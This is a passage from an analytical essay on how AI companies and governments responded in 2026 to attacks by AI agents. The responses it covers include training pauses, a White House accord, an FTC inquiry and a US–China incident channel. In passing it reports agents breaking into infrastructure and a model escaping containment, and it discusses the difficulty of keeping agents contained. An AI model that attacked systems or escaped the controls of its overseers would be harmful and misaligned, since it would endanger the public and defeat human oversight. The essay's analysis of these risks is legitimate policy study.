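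OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside researcher about the design of its models. They deny being the source of a leak. They had warned colleagues that some new designs could make models more capable but harder to monitor, so the allegedly leaked information also mattered for safety. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and outsiders can't tell which account is right.

The dismissals may make other employees more cautious about talking to investigators, even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Wang said she feared that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Such caution would weaken the arrangement with outside evaluators just as it was starting. The dismissals also fit the finding that organisations under threat tend to centralise control, though one disputed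 case can't show that the attacks caused the dismissals.

### What governments did

In mid-September, President Donald Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

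The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could still become a template, as the American nuclear industry's inspection body did after Three Mile Island. But audits that companies keep to themselves would put much less pressure on a careless company than peer inspections would.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has more power. On 30 September an official confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so it may not have been a response to the attacks.

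California's state law on the most capable AI models took effect in January 2026, and New York had completed its own, the RAISE Act, by April. The New York law applies from 1 January 2027 and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. As Kingdon's account would lead one to expect, the binding rules available in the autumn had been written before the summer. Australia held a hearing after the Medicare incident, but a hearing can only gather evidence, and the developer concerned is in another country.

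### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They also agreed to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November. The Hugging Face attack gave them an obvious reason to agree. If agents had broken into Chinese infrastructure instead, Washington would have had to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered it. But CNN had published its account of the near-boarding of a Chinese ship only a week earlier, and the two countries were already discussing AI before the attacks, so it is hard to know how much the attacks contributed.

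Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wants the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The proposal resembles the duty to warn in the 1986 treaty on nuclear accidents, but it is not yet binding. Neither government has said publicly what would count as an incident, who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, as reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

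Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear launches. The Chinese account is vaguer and describes a proposal by Xi rather than a promise by both leaders. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

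The rivalry continued during the talks. On 16 November the United States announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using them in data centres there. American companies are exempt. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and China threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. At the same summit Trump rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

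The chip rule is part of a dispute that began years before the attacks, and nothing suggests that the attacks caused the rule. But it shows that a government can discuss shared dangers and try to hold back its rival in the same week. Doing both may reduce the risk of an accidental war without slowing the race.

### The record so far

The following table shows which responses were new, whether they bind anyone, and how they stood by late November 2026.

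| Response | Planned before the attacks? | Binding? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | No sign of it | No | Two weeks, then 11 days |
| OpenAI's training without live internet | No sign of it | No | Yes, with no criteria for ending it |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | No, OpenAI had planned an October release | No | Apparently |
| Anthropic's pauses | It had made larger changes in April | No | Mostly over by the end of August |
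| Outside evaluators inside companies | METR already worked with developers, but with less access | Only on terms the companies accept | Started in October |
| White House accord | No sign of it | No | Too early to tell |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Yes | It could lead to enforceable orders | No reported result |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Yes, from January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| US–China incident channel | Earlier talks had prepared the way | No | Agreed, but with no published rules |

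Apart from the inquiry, which has produced no reported result, the only measure in the table with legal force is one New York finished before the attacks. The measures that most clearly followed from the attacks are decisions companies made about their own work and can reverse.

The next table compares events with the four predictions.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
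| Restraint | Pauses, a shelved release, stricter training rules and an incident channel | The pauses were short, and no new binding rule seems to have resulted |
| Racing | Major releases continued, and Washington tightened chip controls | OpenAI accepted delays that its rivals could exploit |
| Desperation | Very little | The developer with the most serious incident slowed down |
| Distrust | The dismissals, redacted findings and unchecked repairs | Companies disclosed incidents and gave outsiders more access |

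AI companies, at least, have shown more restraint than a pessimist such as Bensinger might have expected. OpenAI responded to a warning with measures that took money and time, and it responded more strongly to the September escape than to the July attack. People did not simply get used to the incidents. But the response mostly concerned containment, which means keeping a dangerous model from reaching the outside world. Researchers who studied the attack said better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

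The evidence on whether the attacks made developers or governments race is harder to interpret. Companies had already planned to release new models in the autumn, so a release on schedule doesn't show that the attacks made anyone hurry. Showing that would require finding a developer that cut its testing or a government that started a crash programme because of the attacks. Neither seems to have happened by late November.

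The attacks barely tested the prediction about desperation, because nobody died and the victims' losses were too small to threaten any developer with ruin. A company that owed billions in damages might have behaved differently from OpenAI. The attacks also did too little harm to show how well a government would keep the public's trust during an emergency, or whether repeated damage would leave a country less able to cope. The limited harm may also explain why governments did so little. More harm could have brought stronger laws, but the 85-country study of natural disasters gives reason to doubt it.

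Four months is also a short time, since even the treaties after Chernobyl took five months. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and a binding agreement could still follow. The companies could also let their new rules lapse once a competitor pulls ahead.

Too much else changed in the same months to be sure what the attacks caused. Models were becoming much better at hacking, the two countries were trying to preserve a trade truce, and American politicians were fighting the midterm elections. The closest comparison is Anthropic, which slowed down both before and after the attacks. Its changes in April were larger than its pauses in August, so finding faults in its own training seems to have influenced the company at least as much as a public warning shot did.
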